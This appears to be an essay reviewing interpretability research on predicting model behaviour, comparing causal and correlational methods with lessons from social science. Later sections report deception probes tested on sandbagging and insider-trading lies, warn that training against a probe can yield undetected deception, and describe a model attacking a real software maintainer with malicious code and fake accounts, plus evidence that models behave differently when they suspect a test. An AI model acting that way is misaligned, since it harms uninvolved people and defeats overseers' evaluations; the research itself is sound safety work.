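Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, had answered a given prompt correctly. In one of their tasks, the model reads a price range and the price of an item, and has to say whether the item falls within the range. Earlier researchers had found that such models make two checks:

P = the item costs more than the lower limit, Q = the item costs less than the upper limit.

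The answer is "yes" if P and Q are both true. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model represents P and Q, then made predictions in two ways.

The first, counterfactual simulation, applies activation patching to a new task, judging whether a model's answer is right. Suppose the model has just said that $5 lies between $3 and $8, and nobody has checked the answer. The researchers take a second prompt that the model is known to have answered correctly, such as whether $7 lies between $10 and $15. In this prompt, P is false, Q is true and the answer is "no". They copy the activations that carry P from the first run into the second. If the first run computed P properly, P is now true in the second run, and the answer should change to "yes". They repeat this with many verified prompts and do the same for Q. The more often the output changes as the algorithm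 requires, the more likely they judge the original answer to be right.

Value probing takes less computation. The researchers train a classifier to tell "P is true" from "P is false" using the activations that carry P, again only on prompts the model answered correctly. The forecast for a new prompt is the classifier's confidence in the more likely value. A confidence of 0.98 suggests that the model clearly determined whether P is true, while 0.55 suggests that it did not.

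They compared these methods with two older ones. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the words it produced. The other is an ordinary probe, trained on right and wrong answers to predict from the activations at the last position of the prompt whether the model's answer will be correct.

The measure of success is AUC-ROC (AUC for short), the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

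There were five tasks, each with two changes that left the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy, by between 1 and 27 percentage points:

- Price ranges, with a different currency symbol or with typing errors.
- Picking the name that occurs only once in a sentence, with the names of Chinese poets in Chinese characters or with the sentence reworded as a story.
- Giving the country of a city, with the prompt in Japanese or with example cities that all came from one country.
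- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with the options labelled "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B, or with an extra option stating that the correct answer is A.
- Pretending not to know the Harry Potter books when asked where a passage comes from, with longer passages or a reworded question.

On familiar prompts, knowing the mechanism did not consistently lead to better predictions. The ordinary probe scored 0.955 on price ranges and 0.940 on Harry Potter, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.907 and 0.919. The model's own confidence was slightly ahead on MMLU. Counterfactual simulation did better on cities and was almost perfect on names, at 0.999.

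The changed prompts gave a different result. The table shows AUC for six of the ten changes, including at least one from each task. The confidence figures are the best of four versions.

| Change | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Probe on the causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prices: currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
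| Names: Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities: Japanese prompt | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

A new currency symbol lowered the ordinary probe's AUC from 0.955 to 0.627. Counterfactual simulation gave the best forecasts for eight of the ten changes and improved average AUC on shifted data by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Its advantage grew with the size of the change. When the example cities were Vietnamese, the model still got 89% of countries right, and its confidence predicted its mistakes about as well as counterfactual simulation did (AUC of 0.933 and 0.932). With Surinamese examples, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence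 fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation was almost unchanged at 0.931.

The fourth column gives the scores of an ordinary correctness probe placed where the model carries the causal variable, which helps to separate two sources of this gain. The probe is still correlational, but moving it there raised its score on Chinese names from 0.607 to 0.806. Part of the benefit of a mechanism was therefore knowing where to place the probe, and the intervention added the rest. On MMLU the causal variable was already at the last position of the prompt, so moving the probe changed nothing, and the whole improvement from 0.694 to 0.810 came from the simulation.

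Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects on the output but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to get the answer right.

Users of the method also need a correct algorithm for the task before they start, and for MMLU the researchers had only the steps that all multiple-choice questions share. Users also need a reliable way to read the answer from the output. With the new currency symbol, a version that scored the first words of the reply got only 0.624, compared with 0.856 for one that looked for the final yes or no. Each forecast takes many extra runs, and the researchers did not try the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

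### Which rule has this model learned?

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false, using training data that fit two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, the closing parentheses must also never outnumber the opening ones when the string is read from the left.

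| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Training |
| `(()(` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | New strings only |

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but that accuracy could not be used to tell which rule they had learned. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings like the last one. Many models' answers closely matched one rule or the other, with 66 models following the counting rule perfectly and three the nesting rule. A third group of 18 models called a new string true whenever it began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, where it often fails.

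To forecast the rule from familiar strings alone, Li and colleagues looked at how the end of each string attended to the symbols before it. In `())(`, the number of openings minus closings runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The third symbol is a violation, because the count is below zero there. Two kinds of attention head separated violations from other symbols on at least 80% of the relevant strings:

- A violation-detecting head attends more to violations.
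- A sign-matching head attends more to violations if the last symbol is one, and more to the other symbols if it is not.

For `())(`, a violation-detecting head attends more to the third symbol, while a sign-matching head attends more to the other three because the count is back to zero by the end. Either pattern suggests that the model tracks nesting, which is unnecessary for a model that only counts.

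The forecast worked well. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those that showed such a head on familiar strings mostly followed the nesting rule on new ones. The absence of a head was less informative, because 32% of the models that mostly followed the rule lacked one. Single-layer models never had these heads and never learned the nesting rule.

It is less clear that prediction required looking inside the models. When Li and colleagues predicted the behaviour of models they had set aside, they achieved an AUC of 0.85 using the heads and 0.95 using only the models' training settings. Depth and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, largely determined the rule. The heads were more useful when the models set aside had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the predictor's training data. In that case, the AUC was 0.73 using the heads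 and 0.54, close to chance, using the settings.

### Heads that predict a rule and suppress it

Li and colleagues next ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. On new strings, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less, as expected if those heads helped to carry it out. Models with sign-matching heads followed the rule more, so these heads had been suppressing it, even though their presence predicted rule-following about as well as the presence of violation-detecting heads did. The results were the same when they ablated one head at a time or replaced each head's pattern with its average.

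For this comparison, Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on new strings, whereas the forecast had used familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues instead sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can predict a rule while suppressing it, but the heads used for the forecast seem, on the whole, to have supported the rule.

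The ablations also show a weakness in causal tests. They lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of a model's drop correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. Ablating these heads only on familiar strings would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that they hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar data but become unreliable on other data.

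In a second experiment, they studied 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. A model given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should produce a question beginning "Does my dog". It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

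Here the predictor was the presence of an attention head that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in most training sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did so, which makes the head a modest predictor. Ablating these heads changed behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so they neither supported nor suppressed the rule.

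### Why the two studies are compatible

Huang and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the input, while Li and colleagues asked one question about many models. A predictor that works for one of these tasks may be useless for the other. If a model has a sign-matching head and applies the nesting rule to 80% of new strings, the head is present for all of them, so its presence cannot predict which strings are in the 80%, and its AUC for single answers is 0.5. Counterfactual simulation varies with the input, but simulating one model successfully does not show which rule another training run will produce.

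The correlations also have different origins. Across a population of models, training produces both the head and the rule. Both are in place before a new string arrives, so the head can identify the models that learned the rule even if it is only a side effect of learning it. Within a single model, an ordinary probe relies on a pattern that accompanied right answers on familiar prompts. A new currency symbol can change the pattern or spoil the answer without affecting the other. A variable that the model uses is more dependably connected to the answer because the model computes the answer from it.

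Population-level correlations predict less well when training changes. The heads' AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on unfamiliar training settings, much as Farr's law failed in Newcastle.

Huang and colleagues' claim that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour is broader than their evidence. Their experiments support it for predicting single answers under shifted prompts, but the sign-matching heads are a counterexample for predicting which rule a model has adopted. Even for single answers, forecasting doesn't require knowing the model's algorithm. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) found that attention patterns alone were enough to classify a model's predictions as correct or incorrect.

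A study of image classifiers gives more support to forecasts across models. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compare their method to the use of cholesterol levels, which doctors linked to heart disease before anyone understood the biology. They trained networks with different designs and settings on one set of image classes, then tested how well the activations in the second-to-last layer could be used to classify images from new classes. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the original classes could differ greatly on the new ones.

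The best predictors described the shape of the cloud of points that the images of one class form in the second-to-last layer. The researchers relate this shape to the number of dimensions needed to keep the classes apart,

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius, and Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1. With P = 2, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.5, N is 20, and halving D halves it to 10. A lower dimension therefore makes familiar classes easier to separate. Yet networks with a lower dimension and lower utility did worse on new classes, apparently because their features had become too specialised.

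Chou and colleagues then examined 20 publicly available network designs, each released with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on familiar images, but the older weights did better on new classes when they had higher dimension and utility. In those cases, accuracy was a misleading guide to which set would do better. Because the networks were trained in varied ways, this result is stronger evidence than a correlation among nearly identical networks. But it concerns how useful a network's features are after researchers fit a new classifier to them, and does not predict any individual answer.

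### Probes built from interpretable features

The Google DeepMind team found that probes built from sparse-autoencoder features did badly on disguised harmful requests. Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on eight other classification tasks where the test data differed from the training data. They translated prompts into other languages, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used two existing sets of harder examples. The sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations of the same model, Gemma 2 9B.

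In one case, a language model described a feature as mentions of living rooms, and the feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. The feature responded most to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The description was accurate for the texts that people had looked at but wrong about how far the concept extended.

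Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing features whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task. This raised AUC by 0.024 on "living room" and 0.052 on one other task, far less than the shift had lowered it. The descriptions could also be badly misleading. Of the eight "living room" features, the one that performed best on French was described as detecting objects and materials from scientific experiments, and the language model that judged relevance had ranked it last.

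These results do not count against mechanisms, because the sparse-autoencoder probes were as correlational as the ones they lost to.

Descriptions were more helpful in a study of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on examples of a Llama model deceiving people in role-play, then tested it on three other datasets. In one, the model writes a false report about insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). The probe's AUC was only 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on those two datasets reached 0.936 and 0.869, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect the deception.

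The researchers split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They tested components on labelled examples from the new datasets and found sets of 8 to 15 on which a probe trained only on role-play did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. With these sets, the role-play probe scored 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The original probe relied most on other components.

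In practice nobody has labelled examples of a deception that has yet to occur. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component from the role-play examples and rate how well it should transfer. A probe limited to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports. The share of the possible improvement that this achieved was

(0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) = 78%.

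On sandbagging, the score rose only to 0.662, or 25% of the possible improvement. The third dataset was uninformative because the original probe already did well on it. Yoo and Skapars did not ablate the components, so their result shows that choosing more general patterns can improve a correlational method's forecasts, at least for one model and one source of training data. A comparison between mechanisms and correlations should use probes of this quality, not only the weakest available.

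### An experiment that would compare them

A direct test would give both approaches the same models, familiar data and new inputs, then score how well each predicts which rule a model follows and what it outputs for each string. Li and colleagues' parentheses models are well suited to this because their code and data are public. Researchers would base the correlational predictions on attention patterns, probes and training settings. For the mechanistic predictions, they would look inside each model for a variable V that records whether the count has ever fallen below zero.

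Researchers could use familiar strings to test V's role, even though both rules agree on all of them. Suppose the base input is `(())`, which has equal counts and no violation, and the source is `))(`, which has unequal counts and a violation. A researcher copies only V from the source to the base. A model that follows the nesting rule should change its answer from true to false, and one that only counts should not. The patch creates a state, equal counts with a violation, that occurs in every new string and no familiar one. If the method works, researchers could predict which rule a single model follows without studying hundreds of others.

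Distributed alignment search could also mislead researchers about V, because it may find a direction that affects the output only during the patch. They would therefore have to fix their forecasts before seeing any new strings, and hold out whole training settings as well as individual models. The mechanistic approach would have to predict better than the training settings alone, where these are known, and the correlational approach would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones within the same model. If attention patterns predicted as well as V on both forecasts, the extra work of finding a mechanism would not have improved prediction.

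A competition described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test on much larger models. Entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-style mathematics problem will still succeed when the problem changes, for example when a triangle has different side lengths. They may use weights, activations, output probabilities or anything else they can measure. The organisers planned to include at least eight models and 180 problems, 30 of them secret, so a forecasting method has to work across different models and inputs.

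In the organisers' first trials, which used one model, a probe predicted robustness with 58% accuracy and a classifier based on signs of the model's uncertainty reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures varied by several points between subsets of the data. The organisers scheduled the final ranking for 1 December 2026. The ranking alone would not show which kind of account predicts better, because entrants can combine methods and may differ in skill and effort. A more informative test would remove either the causal or the correlational inputs from the best entries and measure how much accuracy falls in each case.

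## Where comparisons with social science fail and where they hold

Social scientists explain people's behaviour without knowing what happens in their brains. An economist who wants to know why unemployment rose compares it with interest rates, wages and trade, often with no chance to run an experiment, and governments use the results to make policy. Neural networks, like societies, have more interacting parts than anyone can follow, so perhaps correlations are good enough to explain them too.

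Social scientists often rely on correlations, but most of them are trying to find causes. According to the sociologist Duncan Watts, in *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*, they almost always use "explanation" to mean causal explanation of the kind that Woodward described. They often fail to establish causes because causal inference is hard and its assumptions rarely hold, so in practice they tend to judge an explanation by whether it is plausible. Watts objects that a plausible story only has to make sense of outcomes people already know, whereas a causal explanation has to predict outcomes they don't. Social scientists use correlations mostly because they lack something better, and some of their best-known failures came from treating correlations as causes.

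### Yule's paupers and Snow's shoe leather

In Victorian England, local bodies called poor law unions supported people who could not support themselves, either in a workhouse or through help at home, called out-relief. In 1894 the social investigator Charles Booth claimed that the type of relief had no relationship to the amount of pauperism. The statistician George Udny Yule disagreed, and in 1899 he published one of the first uses of regression to find a social cause. Regression fits an equation to data and estimates how one quantity changes with each of several others while the rest stay fixed.

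Yule explains in his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, that he measured pauperism as the percentage of a union's population receiving relief on 1 January in the census years 1871, 1881 and 1891, leaving out lunatics and vagrants. The statistician David Freedman prints the equations for the London unions in *Linear Statistical Models for Causation*:

1871–81: ΔPaup = 13.19 + 0.755·ΔOut − 0.022·ΔOld − 0.322·ΔPop + error

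1881–91: ΔPaup = 1.36 + 0.324·ΔOut + 1.37·ΔOld − 0.369·ΔPop + error

The terms are percentage changes over the decade in pauperism, in the ratio of out-relief to workhouse relief, in the proportion of old people and in the population. If a union cut its out-relief ratio by 20% in the first decade while the other two factors stayed the same, the equation gives 13.19 − 0.755 × 20, so pauperism would fall by about 2% instead of rising by 13%. In the second decade, the same cut would make it fall by about 5% instead of rising by 1%. Yule concluded that out-relief caused poverty.

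*Replication of Yule's 1899 Analysis of the Effect of Change in Out-Relief*, a modern recalculation for 32 London unions, found that changes in out-relief alone accounted for 35% of the variation in how pauperism changed between 1871 and 1881. But the estimated effect of a 20% cut in out-relief was 15 percentage points in one decade and six in the next, which one would not expect from a stable causal process. Causation might also have run the other way, since a union whose workhouse filled up in a bad year would have had to help new applicants at home. Because Yule counted people on relief, a strict union could also have lowered its recorded pauperism by turning applicants away, without reducing poverty.

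Freedman (1991), in *Statistical Models and Shoe Leather*, compared studies of this kind with Snow's work on cholera, which he considered a success. Snow could separate his explanation from its rivals by making inquiries door to door, whereas Yule tried to do this with an equation. In *From association to causation* (1999), Freedman argued that the effort to infer causes from such models had not succeeded, partly because the mathematics hides the assumptions.

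In his collected papers, *Statistical Models and Causal Inference* (2009), Freedman complains that neither the data nor earlier knowledge usually settles which variables a researcher should include, what form the equation should take or how the errors behave. He joked about a law of "conservation of rabbits", by which nobody can pull a rabbit out of a hat without first putting one in. He accepted that people could learn about causes without experiments, though his editors say he found dozens of such inferences convincing rather than hundreds.

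Freedman's criticism applies directly to anyone who concludes from a probe's accuracy that a network uses the property the probe detects. It applies much less to someone who only wants a forecast and tests it on new data. It also does not require mechanisms, since Snow's comparison of neighbours established a causal effect without identifying the mechanism.

### A correlation that broke when governments relied on it

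Forecasts can also fail when people act on them. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed from almost a century of British data that wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found a similar pattern in prices, and some inferred that a government could keep unemployment low by tolerating permanent inflation. But in the 1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

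John Wentworth's essay *Gears vs Behavior* uses this as an example of a model without "gears", meaning one that describes how a system behaves but not what is inside it. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted the breakdown by thinking about individual workers and employers, who care about what wages will buy and therefore take expected inflation into account. In its usual textbook form, their idea is

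inflation = expected inflation − b × (unemployment − u*),

where u* is the rate to which unemployment returns once people's expectations are correct, and b is a positive constant. Suppose that b is 1 and u* is 5%. If people expect no inflation, unemployment of 3% goes with inflation of 2%. When they come to expect 2%, they ask for higher wages, and keeping unemployment at 3% now takes inflation of 4%, then 6%, and so on. Data from a period when people expected stable prices would not reveal this, because expected inflation would hardly have varied.

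The 1970s were not a clean test, because sharp rises in oil prices also pushed up inflation and unemployment. But the general lesson, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976, doesn't depend on that decade. People adjust to a new policy, so a relationship that held under the old one may disappear.

Developers could make the same mistake with a network by training it to keep the score of a deception probe low. They might get a model that deceives people in ways the probe doesn't detect. A probe used only for monitoring is more like a forecaster who takes no part in policy. Knowing a circuit would not necessarily protect developers from this mistake. Friedman and Phelps succeeded because their mechanism included people's expectations, which were what was going to change. A circuit describes a network with its present weights and does not explain how further training would alter them.

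### What researchers can do to a network but not to a society

A researcher who has a network's weights can rerun it under changed conditions as often as she likes, whereas Yule could not rerun London's history from 1871 with a different relief policy. She can record every internal value, run the same input again with one value changed, and make as many identical copies as she needs. If a language model's words are sampled at random, she can fix the random numbers or repeat the run many times. She can also train new networks with different data or settings, as Li and colleagues did with 270 small transformers.

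Social scientists often rely on correlations because they can't run the experiments they need. A researcher studying a neural network can't give that reason. She may still have a good reason to stop at a probe, such as that it takes little work. The comparison with social science is therefore weakest when people use it to excuse a lack of causal evidence.

An outside researcher who can only send prompts to a commercial model is more like a pollster than a biologist, because she can vary the question and compare the answers but cannot look inside the model. Even researchers who have a leading model's weights can't afford to retrain it hundreds of times, so they often have to rely on observational evidence to study what caused it to learn something.

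Social scientists have their own advantage. They know what they are studying, since nobody had to discover that a society contains people and households. Yule could rely on officials to count paupers because the law specified who received relief. Social scientists also share many concepts with the people they study. Friedman and Phelps could guess how workers would respond to rising prices partly because they bought things themselves.

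Neural networks have no units of study as obvious as people are in social science. Neurons and attention heads are easy to list, but they often don't correspond to single concepts or variables, so researchers have to find the units as well as the relationships between them. Social scientists also disagree about concepts, such as class and intelligence, but they can still measure something else about the same people.

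Language models can describe their own reasoning in English, but Méloux and colleagues point to several studies in which these descriptions did not match the computation behind the models' answers. Many plausible stories would fit any answer, and a model trained on human writing can easily produce one. Survey researchers have a similar problem with people's accounts of their own motives, but they at least know from their own experience what a motive is.

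The lack of ready-made units makes mechanisms harder to find, but it isn't a reason to prefer correlational explanations, because someone who trains a probe must also decide which property to look for and which activations to read.

### Full access does not make circuits easy to find

Many researchers have inferred from this unusual access that networks should be much easier to explain than brains. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, call this folklore and test it mathematically. They assume that a researcher can read and change everything in a network, and ask how much computation finding a circuit would take.

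One question is whether a circuit of at most u units gives the same output as the whole network on a single given input. Another is whether such a circuit matches the network on every possible input. Trying every set of units quickly becomes infeasible as the number of units grows. Six hidden neurons form only 2⁶ = 64 possible sets, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

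Adolfi and colleagues prove that both questions are NP-hard. This means that, unless P equals NP, no method can answer them for every network in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has disproved it.

One of their proofs turns a well-known hard problem into a network. The problem is to find a group of k people who all know one another. The network has one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. Its weights are set so that a group of k exists exactly when there is a sufficient circuit of

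k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

neurons. Suppose that A, B and C all know one another, and that D knows only C. There are four people and four pairs, so the network has 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 neurons. A group of three corresponds to a circuit of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons, and the network has one. A group of four would need 4 + 6 + 2 = 12, which is more than the network contains. With four people this is trivial, but a fast method for finding the smallest circuit in any network would also find such groups quickly among thousands of people, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

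Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't solve the problem. On the same assumption, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms.

These results concern the hardest cases. The proofs use networks designed to contain difficult puzzles, and trained networks may be more orderly, as they were with the curve detectors and the clock arithmetic. Adolfi and colleagues call their work preliminary on the wider limits of interpretability, and suggest looking for methods that use what is known about a network's structure. Their proofs also concern finding the smallest circuit, which researchers may not need.

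A less ambitious goal is to find a circuit from which no single unit can be removed without changing the output. A researcher starts with the whole network, tries removing each unit in turn, and keeps every removal that leaves the output unchanged. She repeats this with the remaining units until no more can be removed. For 144 heads and one input, this takes at most 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 tests.

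But the circuit she finds may depend on what she removes first. In the XOR network, removing p first always leaves r and s, while removing r first always leaves p and q. Both circuits pass, but each search finds only one of them. This method avoids the computational problem but doesn't solve the identifiability problem.

Full access to a network makes some questions much easier to answer than others. A researcher can find out in one run what a particular change would do on a particular input, which no economist can do. Searching for the best explanation among all possible ones can still be infeasible. This is a good reason to doubt that networks will be easy to understand, but it doesn't justify relying on correlations, because individual experiments are still easy to run.

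### Vague causes and uncounted tests

Some difficulties of social science also arise with networks, including causes that are too vague to test. Yule's out-relief ratio is vague in the same way as obesity in Hernán's example. A union could lower the ratio by moving people into a larger workhouse, helping fewer people at home, or taking in people who had previously received nothing. Each policy would have affected the poor differently, so the figure of 0.755 is not the effect of any of them.

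An ablation is a well-defined intervention if the researcher states which value replaces the original. Describing the result in ordinary words makes the claim vague, though the exact arithmetic can hide this. "Making the model more honest" could mean adding a direction to its activations at one layer or at ten, weakly or strongly, while it reads the question or while it writes the answer. These are separate interventions, and one might reduce lies while another only makes the model refuse to answer.

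Researchers may also try many hypotheses and report only those that worked. In the replication crisis, psychologists and other social scientists found that many published results could not be reproduced when others repeated the studies. Méloux and colleagues attribute much of this failure to research practices that produced false positives. They also mention a neuroscience project in which groups analysed the same data to answer the same question but reached different results because they had made different choices in their analyses.

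Researchers who study networks have even more choices. Suppose one of them tests each of 144 attention heads, with three ways of replacing its output and two measures of success. That makes 864 tests. Even if none of the heads had any real effect on average, chance differences between prompts would make about 43 tests significant at the usual 5% level. A reader who sees only the best result cannot know about the other 863 tests.

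Psychologists responded by registering their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, using larger samples and correcting for the number of tests. With 864 tests, the simplest correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00006. Researchers who study neural networks could adopt these habits with little effort, and they can repeat a test on new data far more easily than most social scientists can. Yule had to wait ten years for each new census, but a researcher can generate a thousand new prompts in an afternoon.

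Repeating an experiment removes false positives due to chance, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same results. Both XOR circuits would pass a preregistered test on any number of new inputs. Méloux and colleagues therefore think that the reforms in econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, are at least as relevant as those in psychology. Econometricians worked out when data could identify a causal effect, and developed sensitivity analyses to show how far a conclusion depends on its assumptions. A similar analysis for a circuit would report how much it changes with a different kind of ablation, set of prompts or starting point for the search.

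### Models that recognise a test

People often change their behaviour when they know they are being studied. Most machines do not, and researchers have no reason to worry about this with small networks that add numbers or match parentheses. But the text a language model receives may reveal that it is being tested.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows how much this can complicate an investigation. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a test that had real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment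 failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

The model had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained the attack by replaying the episode, which no social scientist could do. During long tasks, a model periodically receives a summary of its earlier work in place of the full record. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the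 internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with all 16, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. If the attacks were due only to a mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped them.

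Survey researchers are familiar with this gap between what people say and what they do. In this experiment, its size also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Only three showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues could control every word the model read, but they still had to decide which answers counted as the model's judgement.

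The researchers suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue its task. When they asked the models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the view that he was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more such arguments than any other model. This is good evidence of a bias, but not of a mechanism. The researchers changed the text and read the model's reasoning and answers, and they say they lacked the information about its training needed to explain the behaviour confidently.

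They next tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rates were:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
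| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The models' suspicions could bias these figures in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people, so the test would overestimate the danger. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it received were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of the replay. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave well to pass, so the test would underestimate the danger. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, but the newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, considered it much more often.

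The newer models may therefore have improved because Anthropic trained them to respect limits better, or because they became better at spotting the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell which. Both things changed together from one generation of models to the next, so a comparison across eight models can't separate them. Yule had the same difficulty when his comparison across 32 unions couldn't separate out-relief from strict administration.

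A researcher with access to the weights could go further than Yule by changing the activations that represent a suspicion of being tested and seeing whether the newer models start attacking, much as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5. She would face the same doubt about whether the change had removed only the suspicion. Social scientists try to hide the purpose of a study from the people in it, but they cannot remove a suspicion once someone has formed it.
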